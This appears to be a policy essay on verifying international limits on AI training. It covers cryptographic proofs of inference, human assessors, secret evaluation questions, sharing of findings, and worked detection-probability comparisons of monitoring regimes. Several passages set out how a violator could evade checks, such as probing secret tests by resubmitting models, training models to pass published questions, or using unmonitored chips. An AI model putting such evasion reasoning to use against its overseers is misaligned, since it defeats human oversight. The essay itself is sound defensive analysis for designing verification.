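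In 2025 this was too slow to be practical on a large scale. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove each token from a model with seven billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test in which another system, zkLLM, took only 388 seconds to prove an inference by a model of the same size. That paper's own method takes milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the model's weights and internal values, which a Prover would not want a rival to collect.

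The cost had fallen considerably by November 2026. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, used one chip to prove a 32-billion-parameter model's processing of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proofs with this system take 41–50 times as long as the computation itself. Proving every request would therefore take too much computing, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 4–5% to a site's total. At 6.4 cents each, the 3,200 random challenges in the earlier example of recorded traffic would cost about $205, though proofs for a larger model would cost more.

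Sable is not zero-knowledge, however. Each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Six rounds of 3,200 challenges would come close to that.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. On one H100, it produced proofs for a 400-billion-parameter model at about 111 tokens a second. By default, each proof covers only the single token that follows a 1,024-token passage. One commitment to the weights can support at most 688,127 batches of proofs, and 1,000 chips at this speed would use those up in under two days. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes the limit by masking the weights with fresh random values in every proof.

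With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer can also use such a proof to show how a committed model performs on an evaluation chosen by an auditor. For a 512-token test, the proof took from 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that dramatic progress could make zero-knowledge proofs the most practical method for many questions. Progress has since been dramatic for inference, but an agreement would still need other checks, because proving that one computation took place does not show that no other did. If proofs of training had the same overhead as proofs of inference, proving an entire $100 million training run would cost between $4 billion and $5 billion.

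Sable's proofs also apply only to a version of the model that does all its calculations in whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies from one system to another. Solberg's whole-number version and the original agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of the positions in a sample of text. The operator would have to give its customers the whole-number version, or the proofs would describe a different model from the one in use.

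### Human assessors

Proofs and sealed computers can only apply tests that somebody has already written. A human assessor might notice that the plan for a supposedly medical model includes a surprising amount of data about jet engines, even if nobody had thought to test for that. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could do the checking while automated tests are immature, and later decide cases where the results are ambiguous. There is some precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms.

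The main objection to human assessors is that the parties can't wipe a person's memory as they can a computer's. An assessor who understood a new training method could explain it to a rival years later. People also can't read the largest objects in full. One person reading six hours a day would need about 300,000 years to read ten trillion words of training data, so the assessor would see little beyond what software had selected. People are more useful for short documents, such as an operator's plan for using a model.

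Harack and colleagues would have assessors work inside the neutral data centre and see only what the Prover had approved. The assessors could report only one bit for each judgement, perhaps by raising a flag visible from far outside the building. Afterwards they might be banned for some years from working for any government or leading AI company. For the most sensitive cases, Harack and colleagues consider making assessors live in isolation for years, though they think this would usually be unworkable. They also suggest showing assessors the most sensitive material early in their service, so that the assessors can do less sensitive work while the restrictions last.

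Reporting a single bit protects the Prover, but it hides the assessor's reasons, so nobody can tell an honest judgement from a biased one. A panel with at least one neutral member would reduce that risk. Every assessor is a lasting security problem for the Prover, so it makes sense to use very few, and only for disputes that software can't settle. If a dispute threatened to end the agreement, a government might well accept one foreign expert reading one document.

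### Open systems and secret tests

Harack and colleagues recommend making the checking system public but keeping some of the test content secret. Engineers anywhere could then look for flaws in the hardware and software, and the parties could offer rewards for finding them. If the parties published every test question, a developer could train a model to give harmless answers to exactly those questions.

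If the Verifier keeps its test questions secret, the Prover would have to run tests it can't read, some of them on its most sensitive models. Suppose the Verifier has 1,000 secret questions and declares that they are all about biological weapons. It commits to them with a hash, so it can't change them later. The Prover then supplies its own software, which examines the questions inside a sealed computer and reports only whether any of them are about something else. The Verifier sees this software only after committing, so it can't design questions to get past it. The Prover would need new software the next time, because the Verifier could prepare for the old version.

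The parties could also replace a random half of the questions with ones they wrote together. If a model scored 20% on the secret questions and 60% on joint questions of supposedly equal difficulty, the secret ones would probably measure something other than what the Verifier declared. Experts from a neutral country could read the questions as well.

None of this provides complete assurance. The Verifier may want to check the Prover's checking software, the Prover may want to check that check, and so on without end. Harack and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem, but they argue that each layer makes deception harder, and that a state caught submitting a disguised test would be embarrassed in front of the other parties.

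The Prover can also learn about the secret questions by submitting many slightly different models and comparing the verdicts. An agreement therefore needs to limit how often the Prover can resubmit, as well as limiting the Verifier's queries.

### Who receives the findings

A Prover may refuse even a modest disclosure if it distrusts the recipient. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to find and destroy its banned weapons. They worked for the UN, but many came from governments hostile to Iraq. Iraq repeatedly kept them out of buildings used by the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein. The inspectors had good reason to look there because those organisations had also helped hide weapons programmes.

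The UN tried to reassure Iraq by limiting the number of inspectors at sensitive sites, and in 1998 it sent diplomats with them into eight presidential sites. The inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes whose targets included Iraq's security organisations. In January 1999, American officials told reporters that US spies had worked undercover in the inspection teams.

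After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. This fits the earlier explanation that Saddam feared exposing his security apparatus. The inspectors couldn't know this, because refusing access to protect an unrelated secret looks the same as refusing access to hide a weapon. An AI agreement could reduce such suspicion by sending sensitive evidence to a sealed computer instead of to people chosen by a rival government.

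If the evidence goes directly to the rival, its experts can reach their own conclusions and respond quickly, but the Prover runs the greatest risk. An international body can filter out secrets, provided that both sides trust its staff. Evidence could also go to the Prover's own national regulator, which would report to other countries. Harack and colleagues expect Provers to prefer these indirect arrangements and Verifiers to prefer direct ones, which give them more reliable information. Whatever the parties publish will reach criminals and states outside the agreement, so publication is best suited to verdicts. A government would find it harder to ignore or invent a violation if everyone could see the verdict.

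MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, favours the two leading powers. Its technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. MIRI believes that both countries will insist on verifying compliance through their own analysis.

The sharing rule conflicts with other parts of the draft. Inspectors at a suspected site may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, and the technical body must protect commercial and state secrets. A developer conducting a monitored training run must give the body a copy of the finished model on request. Read literally, the sharing rule would require the body to send that copy to both governments. The body would also have to tell China the name of a Chinese engineer who had reported a secret data centre to it, although another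 rule protects whistleblowers' identities. The draft needs exceptions for at least these two cases.

The IAEA's rule is nearly the opposite. Its standard inspection agreement, which MIRI quotes as a precedent, requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and MIRI notes that staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. The agreement also forbids the agency to pass inspection information to any state, except what its Board of Governors needs to oversee the inspections. The board has 35 member governments, so some information does reach rivals.

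The IAEA's rule would require the United States and China to rely on the technical body's competence and honesty, while MIRI's would require every other member to give its secrets to two competitors. The IAEA's rule seems better for routine evidence, because most of it will show nothing wrong. If a check failed, the body could release the specific records the other side needed to judge the violation.

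AI companies have faced a smaller version of this choice. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says the four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

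A treaty could similarly let the Prover black out details of a report but not its verdict. The assessors would need the right to say how much was blacked out and whether the missing material affected their conclusion. Rival states have more reason than a company and its evaluators to suspect each other of abusing redactions, so a neutral reader should check each redaction against the original text to make sure the Prover isn't hiding evidence of a violation by calling it a trade secret.

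## Combining the choices: a worked comparison of three regimes

A government that refuses to show inspectors a record may still let them visit more often or visit more places. Negotiators need to know which of these concessions can make up for the refusal. The example below compares three regimes for one agreement, and all its figures are illustrative.

Two rival states each own a million equally capable AI chips, running at the speed assumed in earlier sections. They have agreed to ban a kind of training run that would take a violator six months. A violation fails if the other side detects it within that time. Each monthly check has the same, independent chance of catching a violation. Depending on what a violator stands to gain and lose, the Verifier needs a total detection probability of at least 0.5 or at least 0.75.

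Regime A checks only the newest 60% of each state's chips. It collects detailed evidence, including records of network traffic, and has a 50% chance each month of detecting a violation on those chips.

Regime B covers every chip but collects less revealing evidence, such as power readings that a sealed computer reduces to a yes or no. Its monthly chance is 15%. In a stronger version, the Prover also opens selected training records in a neutral data centre, which raises the monthly chance to 25%.

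Regime C starts as Regime A and becomes the stronger Regime B after a year.

| Regime | Detection on the newest 600,000 chips | Detection on the other 400,000 | Meets 0.5? | Meets 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0 | No | No |
| B | 0.62 | 0.62 | Yes | No |
| Stronger B | 0.82 | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |
| C, violation completed in the first year | 0.98 | 0 | No | No |
| C, violation started after the first year | 0.82 | 0.82 | Yes | Yes |

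Each total is one minus the chance that all six monthly checks fail. For Regime A, that chance is 0.5⁶, or about 0.02, so the regime has a 0.98 chance of detecting a violation on the chips it checks. But the 400,000 unchecked chips could supply about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months, and a violator would use those. An average detection rate hides this problem because it assumes that violators choose their chips at random. On that assumption, Regime A would catch 59% of them and look nearly as good as Regime B.

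Under Regime C, a violation that begins before the change and continues after it faces only some of the stronger checks. If it starts on the older chips four months before the change, it faces two of them, and the chance of detection is 0.44. If it starts three months before, the chance is 0.58, so a state that wanted to cheat would start early.

### Cost, secrets and ease of agreement

Suppose that monitoring costs $100 a year for each newer chip and $300 for each older one, because the older chips are scattered among smaller sites. Collecting the more revealing evidence, as Regime A and the stronger version of Regime B do, adds $50 a year for each chip. Each state's chips then cost $90 million a year to monitor under Regime A, $180 million under ordinary Regime B and $230 million under its stronger version. Baker, Kulp and colleagues assume in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*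 that an H100 costs $30,000. A million chips at that price cost $30 billion, so even the most expensive regime would add less than 1% of that a year.

Regime B would cost much more if it relied on security features that the older chips lacked, because replacing 400,000 chips at the same price would cost $12 billion. It is therefore cheaper to use sensors and recorders that engineers can attach to existing machines.

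Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Regime A collects the most detailed evidence, but a government can keep its military work on older chips, which the regime doesn't check. Regime B reveals less about each chip but also covers military chips. A military might object more to one sensor at a secret site than a company would to opening a month of its records. The stronger version also requires records from the military.

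Regime A would be the easiest to agree on, mainly because it leaves each government 400,000 chips to use as it likes. Regime C is also tempting because leaders could sign now and leave the hard part for later. But they would need to make the change after the first year automatic, or a state that had used that year to cheat could refuse it.

If the states require 0.5, Regime B is the best choice, because it meets the requirement from the first day with the less revealing evidence. If they require 0.75, they need the stronger version. Regime C makes sense only if they can tolerate a violation in the first year, or if they keep the older chips switched off until monitoring reaches them.

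A better way to start gradually would be for the states to begin with ordinary Regime B and add the more revealing evidence after a year, so that detection never fell below 0.62. Harack and colleagues suggest a comparable sequence for training, in which the parties first check only completed runs and later extend the checks to earlier phases. Regime C might still be the only option if nobody could install sensors at the older sites in time.

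### When one choice can replace another

Regime B's chance of detecting a violation could still reach 0.75 if the Prover refused to open its training records. The Prover could accept two checks a month instead of one, which would raise the chance to 0.86 if the checks were independent. The states could also make the violation slower, for example by limiting how many chips work together. If the violation took nine months, monthly checks would have a 0.77 chance of catching it.

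Delay has the opposite effect. Suppose the Prover agrees to the stronger Regime B but insists on a two-month wait before the Verifier sees any evidence. Only four of the six monthly checks then produce results in time, and the probability of detection falls to 0.68. The Verifier could make up the difference with evidence that gave it a 29% chance of detection each month, so the Prover would have to choose between revealing its secrets sooner and revealing more of them.

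All these exchanges work because they concern the same chips. The Verifier learns nothing about uncovered chips from better evidence on covered ones, so raising Regime A's monthly chance of detection from 50% to 90% would not help against a violation on the older chips. Even poor evidence about those chips would help more. If intelligence agencies had a 10% chance each month of noticing a violation there, Regime A's weakest point would rise from 0 to 0.47.

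The exception is a violation too large for the uncovered chips to finish in time. A forbidden run that needed 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP within six months would occupy about 793,000 chips, at least 393,000 of them covered, and Regime A would have a 0.98 chance of catching it. But the uncovered chips could finish the same run in about a year, so the exception applies only if there is a firm reason why the violator can't wait that long.

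Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The Verifier has to confirm that the Prover described its declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that the known chips did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden chips. A violator will cheat where the Verifier is least likely to detect it. If the detection probabilities for the four tasks were 0.9, 0.85, 0.82 and 0.3, the regime would catch a violator with a probability of about 0.3, and money spent on raising the 0.9 would be wasted.

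This rule isn't exact, because a violator could split forbidden work between declared and hidden chips, with each part too small to count as a violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for instance by setting the limit for each task at half the overall limit.

Finding hidden chips also has no fallback. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if monitoring fails at a known site, inspectors can have the power cut, and that if the tracking of new chips fails, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. Inspectors can't have the power cut at a data centre that nobody has found. "Every chip" in Regime B means every chip the Verifier knows about, so its figures of 0.62 and 0.82 depend on how complete the chip register is.

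### Independent checks and shared failures

A natural response to a weak point is to use several checks. Suppose a violator has a 0.2 chance of evading one check and a 0.05 chance of evading another. If the checks are independent, it has a 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 chance of evading both.

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of a shared failure that defeats both checks. For example, both might send their data to a computer that the violator has hacked. The chance of evasion becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11. This is more than ten times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failure.

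Reducing the shared failure, or adding even a mediocre check that doesn't share it, can therefore help more than improving an existing check. Making the better check ten times harder to evade would lower the total only from 0.109 to 0.101. Halving the chance of the shared failure would lower it to about 0.06. Adding instead a third check that worked only half the time, but didn't depend on the same computer, would do slightly better.

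The monthly checks in Regime B have the same weakness, since all six use the same equipment. If there is a 10% chance that the violator knows a flaw that makes the equipment useless, the stronger version's detection probability drops from 0.82 to 0.74, just below the required 0.75. Adding a whistleblower programme with a 20% chance of exposing the violation over the six months would raise it to 0.79.

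According to Ansari, the IAEA already combines material accounts, inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images to verify nuclear agreements. If a state falsifies its accounts, traces of uranium on a facility's walls could still expose it.

### How independent are the six approaches?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six approaches to AI verification as "largely independent", and say that each could in principle verify compliance by itself if fully developed. The table lists the ways the approaches seem most likely to fail together.

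| Approach | What could defeat it | What might fail with it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A design flaw, or a back door added by the maker | Other checks that rely on the same chips |
| Recorders on network links | Encrypted traffic, or links too fast to record | Sensors, if the same computers analyse both |
| Power and other physical sensors | Forbidden work small enough to fit within the margin of error | Recorders, for the same reason |
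| Whistleblower programmes | A small, loyal or frightened staff | Interviews, and some intelligence work |
| Interviews | Staff who lie convincingly | Whistleblower programmes |
| National intelligence | Good counter-intelligence and few people to recruit | The other two approaches that rely on people |

The regimes differ most clearly in whether they rely on features inside the chips or devices outside them. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. A power sensor that the Verifier designed would have none of these flaws.

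Recorders and sensors are harder to separate from each other, because they may both depend on the Verifier rerunning part of the declared work. Existing equipment may not let a recorder capture everything that passes between chips, and a recorder with partial coverage would serve mainly to support the reruns. The sensor approach needs them as well, because a power reading can't show that the Prover described its work truthfully. A Prover that learned to fake the reruns would weaken both approaches.

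Designers can reduce this overlap. Harack and colleagues would give each sensor its own protected signing key, so that stealing one key would not compromise the others. They also raise the possibility of putting three recorders on the same link, one from each state and one from a third party, with an automatic alert if their hashes differ. An attacker would then have to corrupt all three in the same way.

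All three technical approaches have trouble with unregistered chips. A chip could contain a lock that stops it from working without permission, but somebody must first find the factories, to make sure new chips have the lock, and find the older chips that don't. A false sales register could therefore undermine all three approaches at once.

The three approaches that rely on people share a different weakness, because a violator can limit how many people it involves. Published lists name 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and probably leave out many others, such as data centre staff. A project with fifty carefully chosen people would give the Verifier far fewer chances to learn about it from whistleblowers, interviews or spies. This weakness affects intelligence agencies less because they can also intercept messages and break into computers. As AI takes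 over more of the engineering, there will be fewer witnesses, though people will still have to build and repair the data centres.

People can also help catch attempts to defeat the technical checks. A hardware expert told Baker, Kulp and colleagues that many people inside a chipmaker would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. Another estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, including graduate students. A Verifier might be able to identify most of them and give each a safe way to report being asked to help cheat.

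On this evidence, a negotiator should count roughly three independent sources of assurance about known chips (the chips themselves, the devices around them, and people) and perhaps two about hidden chips (production and sales records, and people). All six approaches are still worth having, but they are not fully independent, so multiplying together the chances of evading each one would greatly underestimate the chance of evading all six.

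### Signs that a regime is failing

Even a regime that works at first will need adjusting. The parties should agree in advance on what to watch for and how to respond, because during a dispute each proposed change will look like an accusation.

One sign is growth in the computing power that no check covers. The parties should measure this by the total computing power of the uncovered chips, because the danger can grow even if their share of the stock stays constant. If a state's stock doubles while 1% of its chips stay unaccounted for, the unchecked computing power doubles too. The Verifier could then ask for deliveries of new chips to stop until the state explains the missing ones.

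The danger also grows if developers learn to train more capable models with the same computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, allows the technical body to test models trained within the limits. If successive models become more capable with the same amount of computation, the body has a reason to lower the limits.

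Exemptions can multiply because each request looks reasonable by itself. Ten exempt projects with 500 chips each use 5,000 chips, and forty use 20,000. A ceiling on the total computing used by exempt projects works better than judging each request separately, because once the ceiling is reached, a ministry that wants a new exemption must persuade another to give one up.

Late replies leave less time to act on a concern. The MIRI draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it, compared with up to ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If typical reply times rise from two days to nine, the operator may be stalling or may have too few staff. The agreement could automatically double the number of checks at that site until replies were on time again, without the Verifier having to determine the cause. This would give an honest operator a good reason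 to hire more people.

Unresolved alarms need a sequence of steps with deadlines. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then investigating the suspicious site more closely, and then seeking more revealing evidence than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, the Verifier could demand that the state switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. They also consider partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter a state from committing a serious violation through many small incidents that it can explain away. Such penalties will sometimes fall on a compliant state, which weakens deterrence, so they should probably be a last resort.

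If alarms go unresolved because nobody acts on them, the regime needs an agreed response with a deadline rather than more sensors, although no treaty can force a powerful state to carry out that response. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites Iran as a case in which inspectors could identify non-compliance but the consequences took decades to follow.

An absence of alarms can also be a bad sign. If a set of sensors normally produces 20 false alarms a month, the chance of a month with none is about two in a billion, so a month without alarms almost certainly means that the sensors have stopped working or that somebody has interfered with them.

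### Changing the rules without reopening the agreement

Some adjustments will be urgent. The example has assumed that the violation always takes six months. If the computation it needs kept falling threefold each year, the rate MIRI cites, and computing were the only thing that took time, it would take two months a year later. The stronger Regime B would then have only a 0.44 chance of catching it, and the Verifier would need a 50% chance of detection each month to get back to 0.75. Regime C's stronger checks would no longer meet either requirement on the day they were introduced.

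Treaty amendments are too slow for this. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it since it took effect in 1970, though they adapt how they apply it at conferences every five years. The MIRI draft calls for a review conference every three years, and MIRI accepts that this may still be too infrequent. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, it would fall 27-fold between two conferences.

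The alternative is to decide in advance which parts of the agreement officials may change. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes technical changes easier to approve than amendments. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can revise definitions and methods unless the United States or China vetoes the change, while changes to the agreement's purposes or governance require a formal amendment.

The two states in the example could do something similar. The treaty would fix the purpose, the coverage of every chip and the required detection probability of 0.75, but let the monthly detection rate vary between, say, 25% and 50%. Every three months a joint technical body would estimate how long a violation would now take, calculate the rate needed and choose from a list of approved checks to reach it. The states would have to renegotiate only if they needed a rate above 50% or a check that wasn't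 on the list, so each government would know from the start the most it could have to reveal.

The two states would also have to decide what happens when they disagree. Under the MIRI draft, a disagreement over an emergency change restores the old limit, but an unchanged limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. It would be safer to keep a tighter rule in force until both states agreed to relax it. A government that accepted this would give the technical body real power, but the agreed range would make that tolerable.

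Reviews must be able to loosen rules as well, or governments will hesitate to sign. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified the conditions under which it would end entirely. Most only explained how a dissatisfied member could leave. Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. Developers who expect the limits to lapse may spend the period preparing to expand as soon as it ends. The states could discourage this by keeping the limits in force after the period unless both agree the conditions have been met.

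A state that can't get the change it wants may decide to withdraw, so the length of notice matters. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. Finke proposes four months, roughly the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, so that members could leave in time to keep ahead of a country outside the agreement. If checks continued throughout a four-month notice period, the other state in the example would have ten months' warning of a six-month run. If better algorithms had cut the run to two months, the warning would fall to six months. The states could keep it at ten months by tying the notice period to the same three-monthly estimate.
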